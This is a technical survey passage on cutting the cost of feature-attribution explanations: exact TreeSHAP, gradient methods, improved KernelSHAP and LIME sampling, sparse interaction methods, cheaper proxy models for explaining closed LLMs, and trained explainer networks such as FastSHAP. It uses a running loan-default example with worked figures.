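Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) point out in *Green LIME* that developers usually train a model once but run it many times, and that explaining every prediction could multiply the number of runs by 5,000. Researchers who want to keep the original model argue that many of these runs are unnecessary. They reduce either the number of runs *n* or the cost of each run *c* in the formula for computational cost, $C = n \cdot c + f$. Each method relies on an assumption about the model.

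### Using the model's structure

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for single decision trees and for sums of trees, such as the boosted ensembles common in credit scoring. Its running time grows with the number of leaves times the square of the trees' depth.

The method is easiest to follow with a single reference case. Shapley values require the tree's output for mixed cases, which take some features from the applicant and the rest from the reference case. A mixed case reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on that leaf's branch. Suppose only the applicant's value meets the conditions for *a* features, and only the reference value does for *b* features. To reach the leaf, the mixed case must take those *a* features from the applicant and those *b* from the reference case.

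Now restore the applicant's features one at a time in a random order. Restoring one of the *a* features brings the case into the leaf only if the other *a* − 1 are already in place and none of the *b* features has changed yet. If the leaf's value is *w*, that feature's score from this leaf is

$$w\,\frac{(a-1)!\;b!}{(a+b)!}$$

By the same reasoning, restoring one of the *b* features can take the case out of the leaf, and that feature's score is $-w\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. Adding up each feature's scores from all the leaves gives its exact Shapley value.

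Suppose a small tree predicts a 0.20 probability of default for people without missed payments, 0.50 for people with missed payments and low debt, and 0.80 for people with missed payments and high debt. The applicant has missed payments and high debt, and the reference case has neither:

| Leaf | Value | Score for missed payments | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
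| Missed payments, low debt | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Missed payments, high debt | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Total | | +0.45 | +0.15 |

The totals add up to 0.60, the difference between her 0.80 and the reference case's 0.20. For an ensemble of 1,000 trees with 32 leaves each, this method goes through 32,000 leaves. Evaluating the ensemble on every subset of twenty features would take about a billion single-tree runs.

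TreeSHAP relies on the ensemble adding up its trees' outputs, so it doesn't apply to the lender's neural network.

For neural networks, gradient methods reuse the backward pass that software already performs in training. Running the model and then the backward pass gives a slope for every feature, which is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in that feature. This usually takes two or three times the computation of an ordinary run, and that multiple is about the same for four features as for 40,000.

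But a slope describes only the immediate surroundings of a case. Stadler and colleagues note that the gradient is the most accurate description at the point itself but may misrepresent a typical neighbourhood. Suppose the probability of default is 0.10 for someone with no missed payments, rises by 0.20 with each one up to the fourth, and then stays at 0.90. The slope is zero for an applicant with five missed payments, so a plain gradient suggests that her missed payments don't matter.

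Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope over many points between the reference case and the applicant, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature. If the reference case has no missed payments and the applicant has five, the slope is 0.20 up to the fourth missed payment and zero after that. The average slope is 0.16, and multiplying it by five gives 0.80, the whole effect of the missed payments. With 50 points, the method takes 50 forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of features.

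Gradient methods are useful only if the model's output changes smoothly. A decision tree's output is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Customers of a closed language model can't compute gradients at all, as Picov and Goru (2026) point out in *RoPE-LIME*, so they have to use perturbation.

### Choosing better perturbations

KernelSHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, and choosing better subsets of features makes its estimates more accurate for the same number of model runs. One simple improvement is paired sampling, in which the software evaluates each subset it draws and also its complement, the features that the subset leaves out.

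Suppose debt and missed payments together add 0.10 to the probability of default beyond their separate effects. This interaction raises the difference between a pair's two outputs by 0.10 if the drawn subset contains both features, lowers it by 0.10 if the complement contains both, and leaves it unchanged if each contains one. A model that instead added 0.05 for each feature would produce the same differences. The regression therefore splits the interaction equally between the two features, as Shapley values do, and the interaction adds no noise to the estimates.

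Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, also changed the probability of drawing each subset. They describe KernelSHAP's preference for nearly empty and nearly full subsets as heuristic. Their method, Leverage SHAP, uses leverage scores, a standard measure of how much one row of data can influence a regression. Computing a score for each of the $2^n$ subsets of *n* features would defeat the purpose, but they prove that the score of a subset *S* is proportional to

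$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}}$$

Every subset size therefore has the same total probability, so the software can pick a size between 1 and *n* − 1 at random and then a random subset of that size. With twenty features, about 11% of the sampled subsets contain exactly one feature or lack exactly one, compared with about 30% in KernelSHAP.

The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*. Let *Z* be the matrix of weighted subsets in KernelSHAP's regression, *y* the weighted outputs, φ the true Shapley values and φ̃ the estimates. Musco and Witter prove that, with high probability,

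$$\|Z\tilde\phi - y\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|Z\phi - y\|^2$$

where a smaller ε requires more runs. For the scores themselves, this implies

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\, n\, \|Z\phi - y\|^2$$

The last factor measures how poorly a sum of separate feature effects describes the model. If the features act almost independently, this factor is small and a few runs are enough. If the model's output depends heavily on combinations of features, the error can be larger after the same number of runs, though the estimates still approach the true values with more runs.

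In the Leverage SHAP paper's experiments, the method had about 50% less error than the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software, which already uses paired sampling. By the square-root rule, KernelSHAP would need about four times as many runs to halve its error, or twice as many if the error is a squared distance. Leverage SHAP's advantage was especially large when there were many features relative to the number of runs. Both programs can avoid drawing the same subset repeatedly.

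One of their comparisons, on eight datasets, used only five runs per feature, which would be 100 runs for a loan application with twenty features. Explaining the lender's 50,000 applications would then take under three hours instead of almost 28, but each explanation would have more sampling error than one based on 1,000 runs.

LIME can also waste runs on tabular data by drawing perturbations from a wide bell curve around the case, running the model on all of them, and then giving the distant ones almost no weight. Stadler and colleagues instead choose the perturbations in advance with a D-optimal design, a technique from experimental statistics. It places the points to minimise the joint uncertainty of the fitted coefficients, measured by the determinant of their error matrix. With one feature, the design has two points at equal distances on either side of the case. Running the model twice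 at the same point would reveal nothing new, so they scatter the remaining perturbations closely around these two points.

They tested this on a curve with a single feature, explaining 11 points with ten runs each and repeating every explanation 100 times. The designed perturbations gave a lower average error than LIME's at ten of the 11 points, with reductions from almost nothing to 21%. At the other point, on the edge of the data, the error was 35% higher.

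The correlations show a more serious problem with LIME, which sometimes got the direction of the feature's effect wrong. With one feature, the explanation is a straight line, so its correlation with the curve around a given point can change only in sign from one run to the next. At the point with the narrowest neighbourhood, the correlation averaged 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for the designed perturbations, so LIME must have got the direction wrong in about 30 of its 100 runs.

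The design assumes that the user has already chosen a suitable neighbourhood. Stadler and colleagues found suitable widths by running LIME repeatedly, which they acknowledge would be inappropriate for a model that takes a lot of computation to run. If the neighbourhood is too wide for a straight line to describe, extra runs can even make the explanation worse.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose the perturbations in small batches. Their method, EAGLE, fits a linear model to a few initial perturbations and then generates a pool of candidates. It gives each candidate *z* the score

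$$\pi(z)\, z^{\top} V z$$

where π(*z*) is a locality weight like LIME's and *V* describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. Only the candidates with the highest scores go to the black box. The scores take no model runs to compute, because *V* depends on where the earlier perturbations lie and not on their outputs.

They also prove that the information gained from *t* runs with *d* features is at most $2d\log(1 + t/d)$. With twenty features, this limit rises from about 72 at 100 runs to 157 at 1,000, so most of the benefit comes early. In tests on images and tables, including German credit records, EAGLE's explanations were more reproducible than those of competing methods. The proofs assume that the black box is linear near the case, apart from random noise. If it isn't, more runs reduce the estimated uncertainty in the fitted line but don't make the line describe the black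 box any better.

### Assuming that few features or combinations matter

A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, but a language model's answer may depend on only a few dozen of these combinations. *SPEX* (2025) takes advantage of this sparsity by writing the model's output as a sum of separate effects:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

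Here *S* is the set of words that remain in the text, *N* is the set of all words, and each coefficient *F(T)* belongs to one set of words *T*. This is a form of Fourier transform. If only a few combinations of words matter, nearly all the coefficients are close to zero.

SPEX searches for the large coefficients with a technique used to decode noisy messages. Algorithms of this type remove words in patterns that group the coefficients into a much smaller number of sums. When a sum contains just one large coefficient, the way the sum changes from pattern to pattern identifies the words involved. The algorithm then subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which often leaves another sum with only one large coefficient, and repeats the process.

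If there are *s* large coefficients with at most *d* words each, the computation for a text of *n* words grows no faster than *sdn*, apart from logarithmic factors. In tests on three datasets, SPEX reproduced language models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than other methods. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method for attributing outputs to combinations that could handle about 1,000 features. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of small trees to the language model's outputs and extracts the important combinations from them. This is practical because each leaf involves only the features on its branch, which is also why TreeSHAP is fast.

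When a model combines weak evidence from hundreds of words, no short list of coefficients describes it well, but a sparse method will still return a short list. Users can detect this by checking how well the list predicts the model's outputs on a few dozen new perturbations, which takes little extra computation.

Grouping features, as LIME does with superpixels, also reduces the number of combinations, but the explanation can't show which pixel or word within a group mattered.

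In *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021) keep a separate score for each feature but evaluate combinations only within groups. With twenty features in five groups of four, there are 5 × 16 = 80 subsets to evaluate instead of more than a million. Ferrettini and colleagues form the groups from statistics such as correlations, or by testing which features the model uses together. They also try grouping uncorrelated features, since highly correlated ones carry mostly the same information.

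The method assumes that features in different groups don't change each other's effects. Suppose the lender groups income with missed payments and leaves debt by itself. With the outputs from the earlier Shapley example, missed payments score 0.23, income 0.10 and debt 0.06, instead of the exact values of 0.26, 0.07 and 0.09. The grouped scores total 0.39 instead of 0.42, and the shortfall is a sign that the groups interact. Correlations don't reliably reveal such interactions, because a network can combine two features that are uncorrelated among applicants.

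For language models, Picov and Goru propose Sparse-K sampling, which uses $N = c \log K$ perturbations, where *c* and *K* depend on the number of features *M*. They tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting documents. They treated each sentence as a feature and compared the results with the sentences human annotators had marked as relevant. With six to eight sentences, Sparse-K had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.55, compared with 0.30 for removing one sentence at a time.

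They describe the growth in runs as logarithmic, but in four of the five settings that worked best, *c* was equal to *M*, so the number of runs grew faster than the number of features. With eight sentences and natural logarithms, the best setting takes about 19 runs, while removing one sentence at a time takes eight. Part of the improvement may come from the extra runs. They also chose the best setting for each group of questions using the same questions on which they reported results, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

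### Sending the perturbations to a cheaper model

In RoPE-LIME, the closed model answers only the full prompt, once. A smaller open model then calculates how probable that answer is when parts of the prompt are missing. Another method, gSMILE, sends every perturbed prompt to the closed model. Picov and Goru compared the two methods on 50 exam questions with 60 perturbations each, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the closed model and Qwen-8B as the open one.

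RoPE-LIME matched the words that people had labelled as influential better than gSMILE did, with an F1 score of 0.51 compared with 0.37. But GPT-4o-mini may have relied on words other than the ones people consider important, so the test can't establish that Qwen-8B's attributions explain GPT-4o-mini.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers with 1,000 perturbations each, or 50,000 queries in total, costs more than $100. To reduce this cost, they compute LIME or KernelSHAP explanations on a small model, the proxy, and use them to explain a large one, the target. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, cost $0.07. They tested the proxy's explanations against the target's own behaviour. The approach can be combined with better sampling to reduce both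 the number of runs and the price of each.

Before using a proxy for a task, they test it on inputs for which both models give the same answer. For each input *i*, they compute one explanation from the proxy and another from the target, and measure how well each predicts the target's behaviour. The test uses the difference

$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - \tau\, q_{\text{target}}(x_i)$$

where *q* is the explanation's fidelity and τ is 0.9. A positive average means that the proxy's explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own. After each input, they update a 95% confidence interval for the average difference. They accept the proxy once the whole interval is above zero and reject it once the whole interval is below. If 50 inputs don't settle the matter, they reject it.

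Once a proxy has passed, both models run on each new input. The user gets the proxy's explanation if the answers agree, and a full explanation from the target if they differ. On high-school chemistry questions, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B correctly predicted GPT-4o's behaviour on 59% of perturbations across all the questions, and on 73% when the two models agreed on the answer. Explanations from GPT-4o itself reached 80%.

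Fidelity has a specific meaning in this study. A LIME or KernelSHAP explanation is a small linear model, so it can predict the target's output when some words are missing. Its fidelity is the share of perturbations for which that prediction is right:

$$q(x) = \Pr_{z \sim D(x)}\big[g(z) = f(z)\big]$$

where *f* is the target, *g* is the explanation and *D(x)* is the distribution of perturbations of *x*. This can reveal more than comparing two models on ordinary data. In the lending example, perturbations would separate missed payments from overdrafts and expose a proxy that relied on the wrong one. But the measure doesn't compare attributions directly. If the target gives the same answer for 85% of the perturbations, an explanation that gives every word a score of zero can have a fidelity of 85%.

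Their claim of "over 90% fidelity" is relative to the fidelity of the target's own explanations. These are the figures for LIME explanations of GPT-4o:

| Dataset | Explanation from GPT-4o | Explanation from Qwen 2.5 7B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short sentences | 91.7% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 88.0% | 80.8% | 92% |
| Natural Questions | 97.7% | 89.4% | 92% |
| Film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% | 90% |
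| Fake news | 84.0% | 78.3% | 93% |
| Web Questions | 90.1% | 84.3% | 94% |

On the exam questions, a ratio of 92% means that the explanation mispredicts GPT-4o's output on 19.2% of the perturbations instead of 12.0%. On film reviews, both explanations mispredict it more than a fifth of the time.

Liu and colleagues report that the explanations cost 9.5% as much as GPT-4o's own. They divide the cost of explaining everything with the target model by the total cost of their method, including running the proxy, the full explanations needed when the models disagree, and the initial test. The 9.5% matches their figures for proxies that run on the user's own computer, which they treat as free. If the user pays commercial prices for the proxies, the paper's results imply a cost of about 13% with the best proxy for each task and 17% with an average accepted one.

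Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the cost as 11% in a preprint of the same paper. The GPT-4o cost figures for sentiment and exam questions are the same in both versions, and only those for Natural Questions changed.

The saving depends heavily on the task. Even with free proxies, explaining GPT-4o's answers cost 18% as much as without them for the exam questions and 7% for sentiment. The saving is also smaller when the target model is already cheap. At commercial prices, LIME explanations of GPT-4o mini's exam answers still cost 35% as much with the best proxy. The initial test can require up to 50 full explanations from the target, so a user with only 30 answers to explain may save nothing.

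On average, 98.9% of the proxies the test accepted met the 90% standard. For LIME, the test rejected between 20% and 24% of the proxies that would have met the standard, but every target still had at least one acceptable proxy.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped with editing GPT-4o's prompts. They removed the least important worked examples from a prompt for as long as GPT-4o kept 90% of its original performance. Across eight tasks, the proxies' explanations allowed 91.3% as much removal as GPT-4o's own. However, removing examples at random also shortened the prompts considerably, and the proxies' explanations gave about two-thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own gave. The proxies did better at finding deliberately misleading examples. When suspect examples were removed from sentiment prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.0% using the proxies'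 explanations and 94.2% using its own, compared with 87.1% when examples were removed at random.

All twelve models in the study date from 2024, and the best current models are far more capable than GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues expect small and large models to respond less alike on tasks that require difficult reasoning. Proxies may therefore match the best current models less often, which would mean more full explanations and smaller savings.

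A disagreement between the two models costs money but is visible. The models can also give the same answer for different reasons, and then the user gets the proxy's explanation without warning. The initial test limits how often this happens on average, but it can't guarantee that a particular explanation is right. Someone shortening prompts can tolerate a few such errors because the effect on GPT-4o's performance is easy to measure, but a refused applicant who follows one wrong explanation may pay off the wrong debt.

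## Training a network to output explanations directly

Perturbation methods start from scratch for every prediction. A lender that has explained 49,999 applications with KernelSHAP needs as much computation to explain the next one as it did for the first, even if the new applicant closely resembles hundreds of earlier ones. An amortised explainer avoids this repetition by learning from many cases how attributions depend on the input.

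*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim et al., 2024) gives two reasons to expect that a network can learn to output explanations directly. Similar inputs often have similar explanations, and a network trained on related data already computes useful features, so adapting it to produce explanations takes little extra training.

Sharing the work between cases also reduces sampling error. Suppose 400 applicants had identical applications and the lender drew one random order of the features for each. Averaging the results would give all 400 an explanation as accurate as one based on 400 orders for a single applicant, with 1/400 of the work per explanation. Real applicants differ, so an explainer has to learn how the scores change from one to the next, but it can still use what it learned from similar applicants.

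An explainer also gives the same scores every time, unlike a sampling method, though they can be the same wrong scores every time.

### Copying the explanation method instead of the model

An amortised explainer is a kind of student, trained to reproduce the output of an explanation method, such as KernelSHAP applied to the lender's network. A distilled decision tree is trained to reproduce the network's decisions, so it could approve or refuse loans itself, and people can read it. The explainer can't make lending decisions, and people read only its outputs because it is usually a neural network as opaque as the one it explains. Most explainers are separate networks, but AutoGnothi attaches one to the frozen network it explains.

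In the overdraft example, a student trained on past decisions could not learn whether missed payments or overdrafts led to refusals, because the two nearly always occurred together. An explainer instead learns from runs of the network with some features switched off, which show that only missed payments affect its output. For an applicant with both problems, the explainer's training therefore favours a score of 1 for missed payments and 0 for the overdraft, even if no past applicant had one without the other.

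An explainer network reproduces the choices built into the explanation method it learns from. If KernelSHAP replaces absent features with an average applicant's values, the explainer's scores depend on that average too.

### How FastSHAP trains without correct answers

The obvious way to train an explainer is to compute accurate Shapley values for thousands of cases and use them as labels, but those labels take the very computation that the explainer is supposed to save. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train without any. They began with the regression behind KernelSHAP, whose solution for a single input is that input's Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves it again for each input. FastSHAP replaces the unknown scores with the output of a network, $\phi_\theta(x)$, and averages the squared error over all inputs *x*. The distribution *p* draws subsets in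 proportion to KernelSHAP's weights, leaving out the empty and full ones:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S \sim p}\Big[\big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_{\theta,i}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

With several classes, the loss also averages over the classes. It contains no Shapley values, only the model's outputs on inputs with some features missing. A network that minimises it must still output Shapley values, because the loss is an average of separate regressions, one for each input, and a sufficiently flexible network can minimise them all at once. The only best answer to each regression is the set of Shapley values for that input.

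The scores must also add up to the right total. FastSHAP can enforce this by dividing any shortfall equally among the *d* features:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_j \phi_j\Big)$$

This correction makes the smallest change that gives the scores the right total. The true Shapley values also have that total, so the correction never moves the scores further from them. On US census data, the average distance from the Shapley values was 0.023 with the correction and 0.050 without it.

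The refused loan applicant shows how training finds the right scores. Suppose the explainer starts by giving 0.14 each to income, debt and missed payments, which adds up to the required 0.42. The errors below are the actual change in the network's output minus the change that the scores predict:

| Features kept | Actual change in output | Error with equal scores | Error with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
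| Income | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Debt | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Missed payments | 0.18 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| Income, debt | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Income, missed payments | 0.33 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Debt, missed payments | 0.36 | +0.08 | +0.01 |

Each training step draws a subset of the features and moves their scores in the direction of the error. When the three features have equal scores, the errors add up to +0.17 over the subsets that contain missed payments, −0.21 over those that contain income, and −0.17 over those that contain debt. Training therefore raises the score for missed payments and lowers the other two.

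When the network outputs the Shapley values of 0.07 for income, 0.09 for debt and 0.26 for missed payments, most of the errors remain, but they add up to −0.07 for every feature. This pushes all three scores down equally. They can't all fall at once because their total is fixed at 0.42, so the pushes cancel and training settles at these values.

A training step based on one subset is noisy. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 subsets per case and paired each with its complement, a technique that also makes KernelSHAP more accurate.

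The guarantee assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a flexible enough network. Jethani and colleagues tested how close a real explainer gets by comparing its scores with those from KernelSHAP run until it converged. On census, news and bankruptcy data, one run of the explainer was as accurate as ordinary KernelSHAP with 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations. The best sampling method, which draws orders in pairs whose errors partly cancel, needed 200 to 500 evaluations to match the explainer. A user who wants more accuracy can run the sampling method for longer, but the explainer's error is fixed after training.

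In most of these tests, the explainer learned from another network, which Jethani and colleagues had trained to estimate the black box's average output when some features are hidden. This network needs one run per subset of features, while averaging over reference cases takes many, but its mistakes carry over into the explanations. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, they also tried two ways of hiding features that use the black box itself. The sampling methods still needed at least 200 evaluations to match the explainer, so its advantage doesn't depend on the extra network.

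Photographs have too many regions for accurate Shapley values, so the image tests measured something else. Jethani and colleagues divided each image into 196 squares, removed or restored the squares in order of importance, and tracked how often the classification stayed the same. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Method | Agreement while removing (lower is better) | Agreement while restoring (higher is better) | Minutes per 1,000 images |
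|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 454 |
| KernelSHAP with the extra network | 0.54 | 0.86 | 460 |
| Grad-CAM, a gradient method | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train and then 2.4 seconds to explain each thousand images. Its explanations did best in the removal test, but one version of KernelSHAP did better in the restoring test.

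### Learning from rough explanations

Other explainers learn from precomputed attributions. *Learning to Explain* (2021) and *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (2021) apply an existing attribution method to a set of texts and train a network to predict its scores. *Learning to Explain* reports that its network was 5 to 75,000 times faster than six attribution methods, with comparable faithfulness to the black box and more stable scores. The smallest speedups were presumably over methods that were already fast. *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* recommends the approach for applications that can tolerate some approximation error.

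Yang and colleagues, who measured KernelSHAP's instability on restaurant reviews, trained an explainer on Shapley values estimated with many model runs. They reported speedups of up to 60 times. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe its form as

$$\phi_i(x) = W e_i(x) + b$$

where $e_i(x)$ is the language model's internal vector for token *i*, and *W* and *b* are fitted numbers that all tokens share. The vector already takes account of the surrounding words, so the explainer adds very little computation to an ordinary run of the model.

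Good labels are still expensive, but Covert and colleagues showed that an explainer can learn from poor ones. Let *a(x)* be the exact attributions and *ã(x)* a quick estimate of them from a few model runs. If the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero for each input, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_\theta(x) - \tilde a(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_\theta(x) - a(x)\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

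The last term is the variance of the estimates. Since it doesn't depend on the explainer, the network that best fits the rough labels also best fits the exact ones.

For the loan applicant's missed payments, the six possible orders of adding the features give scores between 0.18 and 0.31. An explainer trained on these scores as labels for the same application minimizes its average squared error by outputting their mean, 0.26, which is the Shapley value. The error is then still 0.0033, and no explainer can reduce it further. A developer who looks only at the training error may therefore conclude that an explainer is poor even when it outputs exact Shapley values.

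An explainer trained on biased labels learns the bias, however many labels it sees. Changing one feature at a time gives missed payments a score of 0.31, so an explainer trained on such labels learns 0.31. Covert and colleagues prove that when the training error is at its minimum, the error against the exact attributions equals the squared bias of the labels. Permutation sampling avoids this error because it is unbiased. KernelSHAP is biased, but its bias shrinks as the number of subsets grows, and Covert and colleagues expect it to work too. They warn against SGD-Shapley because its bias is too large to ignore.

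Noise in the labels slows training. For a linear explainer trained by gradient descent, Covert and colleagues give an upper bound on the remaining error that is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the number of training steps. Halving the number of runs per label therefore doesn't always reduce total computation, because the explainer may need more labels.

The approach was reportedly often about ten times faster than existing methods, and more accurate than explaining each input separately with the same amount of computing. It also works for LIME scores. The advantage depends on having enough cases to learn from. For the related task of estimating how much each training example improves a model, the advantage appeared with more than about 1,000 examples.

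### Training on what an explanation does

Some recent explainers don't imitate Shapley values or LIME at all. In *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2025), the explainer gives each feature a probability of being important. Training draws a random selection *S* from those probabilities, and a reward *R* measures the effect of the selection on the black box's prediction. The policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, makes rewarding selections more likely:

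$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(S)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(S \mid x)\big]$$

Computing the right-hand side requires the black box's outputs but not its gradients, so the method works for models whose internals are hidden. The paper reports over 97% less time and 70% less memory per explanation than conventional black-box methods, with explanations of similar quality.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an image explainer, AHA, directly on two common tests of explanations. The deletion test removes parts of a picture, from most to least important, and averages the classifier's probability for the original class as the parts are removed. A low average is good, because the probability should collapse early. The insertion test adds the parts to a blank picture in the same order, so a high average is good.

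Both tests depend only on the ranking of the parts. Changing the explainer's scores has no effect on the ranking until two parts swap places, so the ranking gives no gradient to train on. AHA uses a soft ranking, in which a region might count as 70% first and 30% second. During training, it paints out each region in proportion to its rank, so gradients can pass from the classifier's output back to the explainer's scores. This requires access to the classifier's internals.

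They tested AHA on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet with a transformer classifier, averaging over three ways of blanking out parts of the picture:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| TIS, by perturbation | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| ViT-CX, by perturbation | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.860 |
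| MDA, which searches for the best ranking of each image | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| LeGrad, by gradients | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |

A refinement step briefly trains the explainer on the image before it outputs an explanation. AHA's training rewards good deletion and insertion scores, which partly explains its results on those two tests. On 5,000 of the images, it also came first in a test that fills removed areas with plausible noise, narrowly ahead of TIS. It came second to MDA in a test that takes the size of the scores into account.

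For closed language models, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the answer. They collect prompts and answers from the language model and train a scoring network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The score is called an energy, *E*, and is low for a good match. They then train the explainer to give each prompt sentence a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

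$$E(\text{weighted prompt},\, y) - E(\text{remainder},\, y) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where *y* is the chosen answer sentence. The selected sentences should match it, the others shouldn't, and the last term keeps the selection short.

In its basic form, this method never runs the language model on an altered prompt. The explainer learns from the scoring network, which has learned only what usually occurs together. As in the overdraft example, two sentences that tend to appear in the same prompts may therefore be hard to tell apart. An optional training stage does send shortened prompts to the language model, but this requires more queries. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, not causal.

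They tested the result by giving the language model only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones, and measuring how well the chosen answer sentence survived each time. A good explanation produces a large gap between the two. These are the gaps for biographies that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote from lists of facts:

| How survival is measured | Trained explainer | LIME | Matching words in prompt and answer |
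|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the new text implies the sentence | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.060 |
| Similarity of the closest new sentence | 0.023 | 0.301 | 0.240 |
| Probability of the original sentence | 0.124 | 0.421 | 0.725 |

Rezaee and colleagues give most weight to the first measure because the other two favour methods that look for shared wording. LIME did better than the explainer even on the first measure. Simple word matching, which needs no queries or training, beat the explainer on the other two, though biographies that restate a list of facts are an easy case for word matching.

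### When the explainer is wrong without warning

A user can check a sampling method by running it twice and comparing the scores, but a trained explainer returns the same scores each time. An inaccurate explanation for one applicant therefore looks as reliable as the explanations for everyone else.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a pizza restaurant review that a BERT classifier labelled negative. A full explanation, computed with many model runs, attributed the label to the words "not amazing". The amortised explainer instead highlighted "Better than", from a sentence that said the pizza was better than most chains'.

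FastSHAP corrects its scores so that they add up to the required total. If the scores were far from that total before the correction, they were wrong, and checking this takes little computation. But scores can have the right total and still be assigned to the wrong features, for example if the explainer swapped the scores for debt and missed payments.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues look for doubtful cases in two other ways. They either train 20 explainers from different random starting points and measure how much the explainers' scores for the same input vary, or train another network to predict, from the input alone, how far the explainer's scores will be from those of a sampling method. The user then decides what share of cases keep the quick explanation, and the rest get extra model runs.

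In these tests the further network identified the bad explanations of the two language models almost as well as someone who already knew the errors. The table compares the average squared error of all the quick explanations with that of the half that seemed most reliable:

| Task | All cases | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Predicting whether news is widely shared | 0.032 | 0.025 |
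| Classifying restaurant and business reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Detecting toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

For the doubtful cases, it would be wasteful to throw the quick explanation away. Selective explanations, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their method, mix it with a sampled one:

$$\phi = \lambda\,\phi_{\text{explainer}} + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

If the two have squared errors *A* and *M*, and their errors are uncorrelated, the mixture's squared error is $\lambda^2 A + (1-\lambda)^2 M$, which is smallest when λ = *M*/(*A* + *M*). With *A* = 0.10 and *M* = 0.05, λ is one third and the mixture's error is 0.033, lower than that of either part. In practice the errors are unknown, so λ is estimated from a separate set of cases, with a different value for each level of uncertainty.

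On two of the four tasks, the sampled explanations were worse than the explainer's own, and switching to them increased the error. Mixing the two kinds of explanation reduced the error on all four tasks.

The fallback reduces the saving. Twelve random orders of a 150-token review take 1,801 evaluations, so using them for a fifth of the reviews takes an average of 360 evaluations per review across the whole set. The detector can also fail for the same reasons as the explainer. For example, twenty explainers trained on the same cases may all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar applicant. A lender is safest using sampling for every explanation that could change what an applicant does next, and the explainer for the thousands it needs only for monitoring.

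### How many explanations repay the training

The break-even point *k\** for an explainer is its training cost *F* divided by the saving per explanation compared with a rival method. The training cost consists mostly of model runs. Suppose training uses *N* cases with *m* runs each, while the rival uses *n* runs per explanation. If the explainer's own computation is small enough to ignore, then

$$k^* \approx \frac{N m}{n}$$

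Rough labels lower the break-even point. A lender that explains 10,000 past applications at 1,000 runs each to obtain good labels breaks even only after another 10,000 explanations. If it instead draws a single random order of the twenty features for each application, each label takes 21 runs and the break-even point falls to 210 explanations. The 210,000 runs take seven minutes at two milliseconds each. The lender would have to test whether labels that rough produce an accurate enough explainer.

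Rezaee and colleagues count queries to the language model. Training their explainer takes 20,000 queries, and it needs none afterward. LIME uses 1,000 for a prompt of about 15 sentences, so it reaches the same total after 20,000/1,000 = 20 prompts.

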